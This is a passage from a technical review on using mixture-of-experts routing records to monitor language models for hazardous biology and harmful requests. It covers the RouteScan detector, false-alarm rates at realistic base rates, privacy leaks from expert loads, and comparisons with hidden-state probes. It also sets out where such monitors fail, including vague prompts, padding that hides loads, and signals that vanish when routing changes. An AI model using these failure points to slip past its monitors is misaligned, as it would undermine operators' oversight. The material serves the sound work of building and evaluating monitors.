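| Basis for predicting the expert's use | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "selected" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Label written as in *The Expert Strikes Back* | 0.38 | 0.31 |
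| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Token statistics are barely better than always answering "selected". RouterInterp is clearly better, but its precision in gpt-oss-20b is only about 0.47, so in more than half of the passages that fit an expert's description, that expert never ran.

Labels made with the method in *The Expert Strikes Back* score 0.38 and 0.31 in the test by Lasy and colleagues, compared with more than 0.8 in the original study. Much of the gap comes from the mix of passages. Suppose a label matches 80% of an expert's passages and 20% of all others. With 10 passages of each kind, its F1 is 0.8. With 15 of the expert's passages and 85 others, it matches 12 correctly and 17 wrongly, and its F1 falls to 0.55. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer and tested passages in which the expert ran at all, while the original test used those in which it had its largest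 effect. Their figures are more relevant to a monitor, which has to interpret every selection of an expert.

### Using several experts to identify a topic

Even with superposed specialization, a monitor can often work out the topic of a text from several experts at once, if the topics in each expert are unrelated. Suppose there are 50 topics and each expert covers 11 of them, so an expert that covers virology also covers ten others. Two such experts would share about two other topics on average ($49 \times (10/49)^2 \approx 2.0$), and three would share about 0.4. If all three run unusually often on one text, the text is probably about virology.

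This assumes that the other topics are a random assortment. The measured average of about 11 clusters is well below 16.6, so experts group related topics to some extent, and those that cover virology may often cover bacteriology too. Hazardous and permitted virology are even more closely related and might share almost every expert. Combinations are therefore a reasonable way to identify the subject, but there is no evidence yet that they can identify the hazardous part of it.

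A probe that adds up weighted expert counts uses such combinations without anyone having to describe the experts. RouterInterp would be an odd choice for a live monitor, because it needs the hidden states and a trained sparse autoencoder, and an operator who has those could look for virology features directly. It is more useful during development. If it shows that an expert with a large weight in the probe also handles diodes, the developer knows to test the probe on electronics manuals.

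### Paths through the middle layers

Ye and colleagues agree that single experts mix unrelated concepts, but they find much clearer meanings in paths. They plotted 500 paths of the token ":" through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using only the top-ranked expert in each layer. The colon marked a type in Python code (as in "a: int"), introduced a list or explanation, or separated hours from minutes. The paths look different for each of these three uses. But the surrounding texts also differ, since one set is code and another is full of times and dates, so the plot doesn't show whether the paths differ because of the colon's function or its context.

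In a larger test, they ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish and grouped the tokens that had the same top-ranked expert in every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, 海外 and 境外. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. With 32 experts and nine layers there are $32^9$, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, so words with no letters in common are very unlikely to share one by chance.

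These groups are examples, and Ye and colleagues ran their numerical test on slightly different ones. In each layer, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters by the part of the hidden state that the router uses, then grouped tokens that stayed together from layer 8 to layer 16. Samples of ten tokens from these groups contained 4.3 distinct tokens on average. When they clustered by the part the router doesn't use, the average was 1.1, so nearly every group consisted of one repeated token. An automated rater found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in both cases. The router therefore seems to respond to something more general than individual words.

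The results support the claim that tokens on the same path tend to share a function, but not the reverse claim that tokens with the same function tend to share a path. The word "overseas" might take hundreds of other paths in other sentences. If mentions of pathogens vary in the same way, a monitor that flagged one "pathogen path" would raise few false alarms about other subjects but miss most mentions of pathogens.

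The model that Gu and colleagues studied allows about $10^{29}$ paths. Some of the most common ones handled mainly punctuation, names, verbs of speaking or expressions of time. But the paths in their sample were almost as varied as if every token had taken a different one. Most full-length paths must therefore have been rare, and a monitor would constantly encounter paths that were not in its training data.

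Exact paths are also fragile. Suppose that after a small change in wording, each layer has a 90% chance of keeping the same top-ranked expert, independently of the other layers. A path through nine layers would stay the same 39% of the time, and one through 48 layers less than 1% of the time. Shorter pieces of a path are more likely to stay the same, so a monitor could instead count pairs of top-ranked experts in neighbouring layers. In gpt-oss-20b there are 23 × 32 × 32 = 23,552 possible pairs, compared with 768 single experts. That is few enough to count in a large dataset, but probably too many for a probe trained on a few hundred hazardous texts. No one seems to have tested whether pairs or paths detect hazardous text better than counts of single experts do.

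### Where the three accounts conflict

Ye and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Lasy and colleagues. An expert can handle eleven topics while a path through nine such experts identifies only one topic, just as three experts can together identify virology. Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths may be easier to interpret than single experts.

The two accounts differ partly because *The Expert Strikes Back* describes the passages in which an expert changes the token's vector most, and an expert could easily have one strong effect and ten weak ones. The LaTeX expert, with its ordinary input and specialised output, fits both accounts. But Herbst, Wermter and Lee also conclude that a short label captures what most experts do, which does conflict with Lasy and colleagues' results. Both teams tested OLMoE, and when Lasy and colleagues applied the labelling method there, 19% of the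 labels scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. Their result is more convincing for routing, although they tested only two models, both with fewer experts per layer than Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the short labels originally did best.

### Whether the prompt predicts the answer

All of these studies ran models on existing text. A deployed model also writes an answer, and a monitor that reads only the prompt has to judge that answer before it is written.

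Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that this is possible. They gave Ling-mini, an MoE model trained to follow instructions, three kinds of paired prompts. The two prompts in a pair either asked about different concepts in the same style, asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, or asked for a competition problem to be solved in different languages. While the model read the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within every pair. Once it began to write, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the prompt routing did not indicate which would happen.

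The late layers of gpt-oss-20b, where an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts, are an extreme case. To see how general this was, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last layers, the ones that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph. Reducing up to two layers this way raised the model's error in predicting the text of prompts on four different topics by less than 10%, but the error rose substantially when they included answers. The other 20 experts in those layers therefore do little while the model processes the prompt and become important when it generates the answer, so a monitor that records routing only on the prompt would get almost no information from them.

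Wang and colleagues found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. The effect in gpt-oss-20b was weaker when they removed the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message. Both results fit their explanation that the late layers are already preparing the answer's opening tokens.

Two engineering studies on running MoE models more efficiently found a closer link between prompt and answer. *ELDR* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each expert ran during the prompt and during the answer, using 1,000 requests for each combination of three models and two sets of prompts. The average correlation between the two was 0.69, compared with 0.18 when prompts were paired with the answers to other, randomly chosen prompts.

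Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026), in *KEEP*, compared the most important experts during the prompt with those during the answer, again basing importance on each expert's router weight and output length. In three recent models, the top quarters overlapped by 57% to 59%, where chance would give 25%, and the top halves overlapped by 69% to 72%, where chance would give 50%. Kleinegger and Alistarh then fitted a linear map in each layer to predict each expert's importance in the answer from the prompt's expert frequencies. The models kept at least 99% of their accuracy when only the predicted top half of the experts was available for writing the answer, and 90% to 97% when only the top quarter was.

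These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Choi and colleagues' prompts ranged over code, mathematics, medicine and law in one set and over dozens of languages in the other. A medical question usually gets a medical answer, and a question in Russian an answer in Russian, so the experts that mark those differences run in both phases. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differed in only one respect. The prompt therefore seems to predict the broad character of the answer's routing, but often fails to predict finer differences. (Answer length may also matter. Choi and colleagues stopped answers at 512 tokens in their serving tests, while a reasoning model may write thousands.)

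In hazardous biology, a monitor could probably predict from prompt routing that the answer will be about virology. It is harder to predict whether the answer will contain a hazardous method, which is a more specific question and may not be settled until the model is writing. A user can also ask for something dangerous in a vague prompt, such as a request to continue with the next step. A monitor should therefore make a first, low-compute judgement from the prompt routing and keep reading the routing throughout the answer, including any reasoning that the user doesn't see.

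### What to log, and for how long

The most flexible record is the list of selected experts for every token and layer, in order of rank. Keeping the order takes no extra space, and a developer needs it to reconstruct the paths that Ye and colleagues studied. The developer can later turn the list into counts, pairs or paths and compare them on labelled data.

A deployed monitor can probably make do with counts. Choi and colleagues compared four ways of summarising a prompt's routing. For each, they asked whether prompts with similar summaries went on to use similar experts in their answers, and measured the agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect:

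| Summary of the prompt's routing | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Whether each expert ran at least once | 0.470 |
| Sum of the router's probabilities | 0.673 |
| Number of times each expert ran | 0.749 |
| The same count, with more weight on rarely used experts | 0.764 |

The first summary does badly because nearly every expert runs at least once in a long prompt. Counts also beat the probabilities, which include experts that the router didn't select. The last row weights each expert by $\log\frac{C+1}{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of sample prompts in which it ran, out of $C$. With 1,000 prompts, an expert that ran in 990 of them gets a weight of 0.01, and one that ran in 50 gets 2.98. This weighting might suit a rare subject such as hazardous virology, but the gain here was small. The table also measures how well prompts predict answers, not hazard detection.

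Recording the highest probability that the router gives to any expert could also help a monitor detect text unlike anything in its training data, for which its other readings may be unreliable. This probability fell when Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens of ordinary texts.

The middle layers are the natural place to start, but the best layers depend on the model. Choi and colleagues used sample data to pick the most useful layers for each model. Leaving some layers out always helped, but only by 0.005 to 0.032 on the scale of the table above, so it makes sense to log every layer during development and drop some later. Before relying on routing in late layers during the prompt, it is best to compare two unrelated prompts to see whether the model behaves like gpt-oss-20b.

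Expert use should also be measured over short windows of the answer. Suppose an expert runs on 12.5% of ordinary tokens and 25% of hazardous ones, and a 2,000-token answer contains 100 hazardous tokens in a row. Over the whole answer, the expert's rate is 13.1%, which is less than one standard error above normal even if we treat the tokens as independent. In a 100-token window covering the hazardous tokens, the rate is 25%, almost four standard errors above normal. The windows should overlap so that a hazardous passage isn't split between two. Each additional window adds a chance of a false alarm, so the threshold must be higher than for a single measurement. For gpt-oss-20b, the counts for one window fit in 768 bytes, compared with 6,000 bytes for the full list of selections.

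The prompt has a similar problem when it begins with long operator instructions. If the instructions take 1,900 tokens and the user's message takes 100, the message makes up only 5% of the counts. Counting the user's message separately avoids this, and it is best not to count the chat template at all.

Choi and colleagues point out that a simple monitor can miss the routing for most of a conversation. To save computation, operators often store the model's intermediate results for text it has already read, such as earlier turns in a conversation. When the model reuses these results, its router doesn't run on that text again. If a user adds 50 tokens to a conversation of 3,000, the monitor would record the routing of fewer than 2% of the tokens. They solve this by storing expert counts with each block of saved results and adding them up when the model reuses the blocks. The counts take up less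 than 1% as much memory as the saved results.

The examples used to train the monitor should come from the same model that it will watch. Wang and colleagues found that solutions to one mathematics problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts when they came from different models, and much more when one model solved the problem repeatedly. The 60% is the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across both sets, so two sets of equal size would have about three quarters of their experts in common. A probe trained on another model's answers, or on textbook passages, would learn from routing that differs from what the monitored model produces when it writes about the same thing.

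## Training and scoring a detector of harmful requests

In *ROUTESCAN*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a complete detector from expert counts and tested it on four models. RouteScan flags harmful requests in general, such as requests for malware or hate speech, and its tests do not measure hazardous knowledge separately. It is still a useful example because a monitor for hazardous biology would need the same steps and could fail in the same ways.

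Lv and colleagues intended RouteScan for an outside auditor, such as a regulator, who should not see what users write. The company running the model would give the auditor only a measure of how much work each expert did during prefill. RouteScan therefore classifies the request without any information about whether the model went on to comply.

### From expert counts to a risk score

A graphics chip (GPU) runs each expert as a batch of parallel threads, and an expert that receives more tokens needs more threads. Lv and colleagues therefore use thread counts in place of token counts. In their check on OLMoE, thread counts rose linearly with token counts over 4,923 expert runs. An operator who can log the router doesn't need thread counts, because counting how often it selects each expert gives the same information.

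Let $n_{l,e}$ be the load of expert $e$ in layer $l$. RouteScan first divides it by the layer's total,

$$p_{l,e}=\frac{n_{l,e}}{\sum_{e'} n_{l,e'}},$$

which removes most of the effect of prompt length. It then adds four numbers per layer to describe how widely the load is spread over the layer's $E$ experts:

- the share of experts that ran at all, $v_{\text{act}}$;
- the effective share, $v_{\text{eff}}=e^{H(p)}/E$, where $H(p)=-\sum_e p_e\ln p_e$ is the entropy of the loads;
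- the gap between them, $v_{\text{act}}-v_{\text{eff}}$;
- the concentration, $1-v_{\text{eff}}/v_{\text{act}}$.

The quantity $e^{H(p)}$ acts as a count of the experts that matter. If three experts share the load equally it is 3, and if one of them does nearly all the work it is close to 1. Here are two prompts of ten tokens in a toy layer with four experts, two of which run on each token:

| Loads | Normalized loads | Share that ran | Effective share | Gap | Concentration |
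|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 4, 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 9, 9, 1, 1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The effective shares are almost equal, but the last two columns show that the second prompt used every expert, including two that it used very little.

For gpt-oss-20b this makes 768 normalized loads and 96 layer statistics, or 864 numbers per prompt. A classifier that can use all 864 may latch on to accidents of its training prompts, so RouteScan first gives every number a reliability score with three factors:

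$$\rho_j=\text{separation}_j\times\text{consistency}_j\times\text{prior}_j .$$

The first factor is high if the number differs between harmful and harmless prompts by a similar amount in every training benchmark. The second is high if the difference keeps the same direction across benchmarks and random resamples. The third lowers the scores of features from late layers and features whose signal comes mostly from borderline cases. Because the factors are multiplied, an expert that perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts in one benchmark but reverses direction in another gets a low score. RouteScan selects features in order of score, starting with the highest, until they account for a target share of the total score. It sets a higher target when the scores are spread over many features.

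It then fits a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features into a single score $s$. A last step, Platt calibration, converts $s$ into a probability,

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted on prompts held back from the regression. RouteScan flags a prompt if $\hat p$ is at least 0.5.

Favouring features that work across benchmarks would also suit a biology monitor. If the hazardous texts came from several sources, this method would prioritise experts that respond to all of them over experts that respond to the layout of one source.

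### Results on unseen benchmarks

Lv and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE on two types of GPU, and trained a separate detector for each of the eight combinations of model and GPU. The harmful prompts came from published benchmarks. To make the harmless ones, they replaced the harmful words or names in each prompt with safe alternatives and kept the rest of the phrasing. In each round, they trained the detector on all but one of the benchmarks and tested it on the remaining one.

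| Held-out benchmark | AUROC | Accuracy at the 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.964 to 0.999 | 92.5% to 98.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.981 to 0.993 | 88.8% to 94.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.967 to 0.986 | 89.8% to 95.5% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.919 to 0.982 | 84.6% to 92.5% |

The AUROC is high everywhere, so the detectors rank harmful prompts above harmless ones very well. Accuracy is lower because it also depends on the 0.5 threshold, which may work poorly on a new benchmark even if it works well on the training benchmarks.

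Lv and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but we can work them out. They do give the F1 score, and every harmful prompt has one harmless partner, so the two classes should be the same size. With accuracy $A$ and F1 score $F$, the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches is

$$\text{detection}=\frac{F(1-A)}{1-F},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{false alarms}=2(1-A)-(1-\text{detection}).$$

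For DeepSeek on the first type of GPU, with HarmBench held out, $A=0.8875$ and $F=0.8989$. The detector caught nearly every harmful prompt, but it also flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. With AdvBench held out, $A=0.9548$ and $F=0.9528$, which gives 91% detection and a false-alarm rate below 1%. The false-alarm rate was therefore over twenty times as high with HarmBench held out as with AdvBench, although the model and the nominal threshold were the same, so an operator using such a detector would not know beforehand which rate to expect.

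OLMoE's accuracy on AdvBench also depended on the GPU. It was 94.0% on one and 98.5% on the other, which is surprising because a model should select nearly the same experts on both. Small changes in measurement or fitting can evidently move the results by a few points, so ranking the four models by these numbers would be unwise.

In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise, for instance inside a role-play. They trained on plain harmful prompts plus one jailbreak method and tested on two other methods, in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The AUROC for the new methods was between 0.954 and 1.000. This looks even better than the main result, but the harmless prompts in the test had no disguise. A detector that simply recognised unusual, elaborate prompts would do just as well, and it would also flag a novelist who set up a harmless role-play.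 Wrapping the harmless prompts in the same disguises would have settled the matter. (Attacks that aim at the router itself are a separate problem.)

### Words, topics and intent

Vocabulary could account for all of the main result. The harmful and harmless versions of a prompt have the same phrasing by design, and in an early check of the method Lv and colleagues write that each pair "differs mainly in risk-related keywords". If "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make bread", a program that looks for the word "bomb" can tell the two apart. The held-out benchmark only partly guards against this, because requests for bombs, malware and drugs, and the words for them, recur in all such collections.

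Lv and colleagues report no results for a word-counting classifier, which is the obvious control, or for any other text classifier. The omission matters because word counts performed nearly as well as hidden-state probes in the study by Wang and colleagues.

The pairs do fix the other problem found in that study, where the probes had learned how harmful requests are phrased. After training on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, those probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar benchmarks. RouteScan transfers much better, perhaps because its training pairs don't differ in phrasing and because it trains on several benchmarks at once. Its test is also easier, because Lv and colleagues made the test pairs by the same replacement method as the training pairs. Any oddity that the replacement leaves in the harmless prompts, such as an unlikely combination of words,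 would appear in both sets.

Wang and colleagues also asked three language models whether each prompt was harmful. Without any training for the task, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset tested. An operator who has the text can do the same, so a routing detector would need some other advantage, such as using much less computation. RouteScan's auditor doesn't have the text, so even a signal that comes entirely from vocabulary could be useful.

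Replacing the harmful words usually changes the topic too. Four requests make the difference between topic and intent clearer:

| | About explosives | About baking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How to make a bomb | How to hide an allergen in a colleague's cake |
| Harmless | How airport scanners find explosives | How to make bread |

RouteScan's pairs resemble the bomb and bread examples. A detector for the word "bomb", the topic of explosives, or harmful intent would separate those two. The scanner and cake questions are needed to tell which of these a monitor detects. A topic detector would flag the question about airport scanners and miss the cake question about the allergen.

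A detector trained on expert routing may mostly detect topic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found that routing depends much more on a request's topic than on its harmful intent or on whether the model refuses it. A perfect RouteScan score is therefore unsurprising when the harmful requests are about bombs and the harmless ones are about bread. The greater concern is whether RouteScan can distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same topic, which is harder.

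*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared expert loads in DeepSeek-V2-Lite for synthetic healthcare prompts about different illnesses, with 100 prompts for each. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 had clearly different loads for the common cold and haemophilia, but only 85 did for liver cancer and colon cancer. The cutoff was strict enough that chance alone should produce less than one such expert. Closer topics leave a detector fewer experts to use, and hazardous virology is probably closer to permitted virology than one cancer is to another. Still, 85 experts would be plenty for a detector. The prompts also differed in vocabulary, since those about liver cancer presumably mention the liver, so the number of experts that respond to a difference in content alone could be much smaller.

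RouteScan's results don't show whether it would detect hazardous biology. Lv and colleagues report one score per benchmark and none for individual kinds of harm, so a detector that missed every biology question could still do well overall. WMDP's exam questions also look nothing like the requests RouteScan was trained on. It would be easy to run the trained detector unchanged on WMDP questions and on harmless biology questions in the same format. If it couldn't tell the hazardous questions from the harmless ones, a biology monitor would need its own training data.

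### A weaker signal in Mixtral

Siddiky measured the raw difference in routing between ten benign and ten harmful prompts in Mixtral 8x7B, rather than a detector's score. For each of the model's 256 experts (eight per layer), Siddiky computed the expert's share of the selections in its layer and averaged that share over each group of prompts.

An expert counted as leaning towards one group if the two averages differed by at least 0.05 and the larger was at least 0.08 (the average share is 0.125). By this rule, 216 experts were common to both groups, 22 leaned towards benign prompts and 18 towards harmful ones. The spread of the load was nearly the same for both groups. By the measure $e^{H(p)}$, which RouteScan also uses, benign prompts used 6.7 of the eight experts in an average layer and harmful prompts used 6.9. The gap was slightly wider in the last eight layers, where benign prompts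 used 6.8 and harmful prompts 7.1.

Even the 40 experts that lean one way may include a good many accidents. Suppose each prompt had 15 tokens and every token picked two of the eight experts at random. An expert's share would then vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.056, and the difference between two groups of ten prompts would have a standard error of

$$0.056\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{10}}\approx 0.025 .$$

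A gap of 0.05 is two standard errors, so about 12 of the 256 experts would pass the first threshold by chance. In practice, tokens in the same prompt tend to go to the same experts, which makes chance gaps more common. Siddiky also chose the thresholds after looking at the results and did not check the 40 experts on new prompts.

These small differences do not contradict RouteScan's high AUROC, because a detector can add many weak signals together. Suppose each of $m$ experts has an average load that differs between the two kinds of prompt by $d$ standard deviations. If the loads are independent and normally distributed, the best weighted sum of them has

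$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(d\sqrt{m/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d=0.25$, one expert alone reaches an AUROC of 0.57, which is barely better than guessing, but 100 such experts reach 0.96. Real loads are correlated, so it would take more than 100. Mixtral may also be an unusually poor place to look, given its few experts and its weak preferences for subjects. Siddiky's numbers are a good argument against an alarm that watches a handful of "harmful experts", but they say little about a detector that combines hundreds of counts.

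### One harmful request in ten thousand

RouteScan's test sets are half harmful. Real traffic is nothing like that. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful and that a detector catches 90% of them, with false alarms on 10% of the rest. (The detectors above do somewhat better than this on some benchmarks and worse on others.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 90 | 10 |
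| 999,900 harmless requests | 99,990 | 899,910 |

The 90 true alerts come with 99,990 false ones, so a reviewer would read about 1,100 flagged requests for each harmful one. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could raise only 90 false alerts, or about 1 for every 11,000 harmless requests.

A test on a few hundred requests can't establish that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 11,000. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless requests, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly $3/n$. Establishing a rate below 1 in 11,000 therefore takes about 33,000 harmless requests without a false alarm, and the benchmarks that Lv and colleagues use contain hundreds of requests.

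Those 33,000 would also have to be ordinary requests. Lv and colleagues report no results on everyday user traffic. Every harmless prompt in their experiments is a harmful one with some words replaced, so the detector was neither trained nor tested on requests to debug a spreadsheet or summarise a contract. It might give all such requests a very low score, which would make the false-alarm rate in practice much lower than the benchmarks suggest. It might also give some of them arbitrary scores. Running the detector on a large sample of normal traffic would show which happens, and would need very little labelling because nearly all of the requests are harmless.

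The rarity of harm also changes the meaning of RouteScan's calibrated probability. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in a test set where half of the prompts are harmful. To convert it to real traffic, we multiply those odds by the odds of harm in that traffic:

$$9\times\frac{100}{999{,}900}\approx 0.0009 .$$

The request has about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. It would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance, and a calibration fitted on a few hundred prompts cannot distinguish 0.9999 from 0.999.

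A detector with 10% false alarms can still be useful as a first filter that passes a tenth of the traffic to a slower and more accurate check, such as a large language model that reads the text. If the second check catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless ones, the two together produce 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. These counts hold only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both react to the word "bomb", for example, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

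Counting alerts per user has the same weakness, because false alarms can cluster on the same people. A virologist asks about viruses every day. If the detector responds to virology, it will flag that person almost every time, and the accounts with the most alerts will belong mainly to professionals. Ten flags in a row are therefore much weaker evidence of harm than they would be if each harmless request had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm.

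### What the counts reveal about users

The argument for RouteScan depends on the auditor learning little else about the user. A token-by-token log of expert selections reveals far too much, since the decoder in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* recovered 91.2% of the tokens from one. RouteScan keeps a much coarser record, the total load on each expert over the whole prompt, which discards the order of the tokens.

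Lv and colleagues tested whether someone could rebuild the prompt from these totals. They turned synthetic clinical notes into medical questions, then trained a model to reconstruct each question from its totals. The reconstructions shared few words with the originals, with an F1 score of 0.16. The attack recovered no names, dates, ages or other exact details, and a language model that checked 54 reconstructions found no sensitive facts in them.

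That is encouraging, but it covers only one attack. Zero successes in 54 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, and an attack with a better decoder or more training data might succeed more often. Ding (also one of the RouteScan researchers) and colleagues report a 99.8% success rate at inferring patients' private inputs from a model's expert activity. Their prompts followed templates, though, and working out which illness fills a gap in a known sentence is much easier than rebuilding a sentence from nothing, so the two results are less contradictory than they seem.

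A capacity calculation suggests that adding up the expert loads protects long documents from reconstruction much better than short messages. In gpt-oss-20b, a 50-token prompt produces 200 selections per layer, and there are $\binom{231}{31}$ ways to divide 200 selections among 32 experts. The totals can therefore hold up to about 128 bits for one layer and about 3,000 bits for all 24 layers. Fifty tokens of text need at most 880 bits, so the totals could in principle encode the entire prompt, although the layers carry overlapping information and the real content must be well below the limit. For a 10,000-token document, the limit rises only to about 8,700 bits, which is less than one bit per token and too little to reconstruct ordinary text in full.

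The totals can reveal the subject even where the wording is safe. Lv and colleagues trained probes to infer three general facts about the patient from the loads. On types of medical scenario that the probes had not seen, the AUROC was 0.75 for whether the question concerned cancer, but only 0.43 for whether the problem was recent and 0.45 for whether it was severe, both no better than guessing. The cancer signal is weak, and only about half of that probe's most confident predictions were correct, but it might still interest an insurer.

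*CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) found a stronger effect in an MoE that processes DNA instead of text. Using only the 192 expert counts for a stretch of 1,024 tokens, a simple classifier identified the correct source organism out of 16 in 54.9% of cases, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This is expected, since a monitor for hazardous biology relies on the counts revealing the subject. An auditor who can tell from the counts that a user is asking about dangerous viruses can train another detector on the same record to look for cancer, pregnancy or politics.

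Tan and colleagues, whose attack identifies documents in a model's fine-tuning data, tried adding random noise to the expert loads before releasing them. They found no setting that removed most of the help the loads gave the attack and kept the loads accurate. In OLMoE without noise, the loads let the attack catch 8.4 percentage points more of the training documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Moderate noise reduced this gain to 5.6 points. Heavy noise reduced it to 1.6 points, but the loads then had a correlation of only 0.59 with their true values.

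Yang and Liu had more success with padding, which adds dummy tokens until every expert in a layer appears as busy as the busiest one. It cut the classifier's accuracy from 54.9% to 8.9% and increased the data sent by 38%. But padding hides the pattern from an auditor as thoroughly as from a spy, so RouteScan would have almost no signal if it read padded loads. Padding suits an operator who logs the router internally and wants to hide the loads from everyone else.

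The scheme Lv and colleagues propose already requires the auditor to trust the company to report its measurements honestly. In a simpler arrangement, which they do not test, the company would run an agreed text classifier itself and send the auditor one score per request. This would reveal far less than sending 864 numbers and would probably be more accurate. The auditor would lose the ability to apply a new detector to old records. That ability is valuable while detectors are still improving, but it would also let someone search the same records for cancer patients.

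## Comparing routing with hidden states, and the case of deception

RouteScan's auditor sees only expert loads, but an operator who runs the model can also read its hidden states. A routing monitor is useful to that operator only if it detects something a hidden-state probe misses, or detects the same thing more reliably or with less compute.

### How much each step discards

As explained earlier, routing cannot contain information that the hidden state at the same layer and token lacks. For example, a linear probe with weights $a$ on the logits $r = Wh$ calculates

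$$a^\top r = a^\top W h = (W^\top a)^\top h ,$$

which is also a linear probe on the hidden state, with weights $W^\top a$. Those weights always lie in the router-visible part of the hidden state that Ye and colleagues isolate. A probe on the hidden state can use that part and the router-blind part too.

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, measured how much a monitor loses at each step. They gave models a mathematics problem and a solution up to a certain step, and asked whether that step was correct. Their 290 pairs of solutions each had one correct step and one with an error. They recorded several signals at the last token of the step, in one middle layer, and trained linear probes to tell the wrong steps from the correct ones. These are the AUROCs:

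| Model | Hidden state entering the router | Router logits | Weights of the selected experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.868 | 0.792 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.873 | 0.815 | 0.790 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.872 | 0.818 | 0.743 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 0.865 | 0.831 | 0.688 |
| Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | 0.862 | 0.826 | 0.733 |
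| gpt-oss-20b | 0.837 | 0.801 | 0.715 |

On average, using the logits instead of the hidden state lowers the score by about 0.04, and keeping only the selected experts lowers it by another 0.10. A classifier that counted words and word pairs in the step scored 0.74, higher than the selected experts' weights scored in four of the eight models. In gpt-oss-120b, a record of which experts ran, without their weights, scored only 0.670.

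A monitor that reads one token should therefore record the logits if it can. The difference may shrink over a whole document. In Tan and colleagues' earlier experiment on fine-tuning data, counts of selected experts worked about as well as averaged probabilities.

Du and colleagues also tested whether the information in a model's routing affects its verdict on a step. They kept the text fixed and replaced its router logits with logits recorded on a solution to another problem. If routing conveyed correctness, logits from a wrong step should push the model further towards answering "incorrect" than logits from a correct step. Replacing the logits in one layer produced no clear difference in any of nine models, and replacing them in every layer produced one only in gpt-oss-20b. Replacing the hidden state after a single layer produced the expected difference in eight of the nine.

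Replacing the logits everywhere did change the models' judgments, so the test was not too weak to have an effect. Routing seems to reflect whether a step is correct, but that information seems to have little effect on the answer. A monitor could still work, since it only has to read the signal, but a change in routing might remove the signal without changing the model's judgment.

### Where routing can still do better

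The argument above compares routing and hidden states at the same layer. In practice, researchers often compare routing from every layer with the hidden state from only one, and routing can perform better in that comparison.

Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, used the routing weights from all layers of three MoE models as a text embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared this embedding with the last layer's hidden state. When at least one of the two misjudged how similar a pair of sentences was, the other usually got it right. Adding the two similarity scores worked better than using either alone. This is consistent with routing being computed from hidden states, because the last layer may not preserve the information in the middle layers' hidden states.

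They also present the low rank correlation between the two methods' scores, 0.51, as a sign that the methods capture different things. This is weak evidence, because hidden-state scores for the same sentence under different prompt wordings correlated almost as weakly, at 0.52. Routing scores were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.63 between prompts, which is useful in a monitor that has to handle varied phrasing.

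Reading many layers adds information. Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, predicted a router's logits in OLMoE from the experts selected in earlier layers. The experts selected in the layer just before explained 60% of the variance, and those selected in eleven layers together explained 67%.

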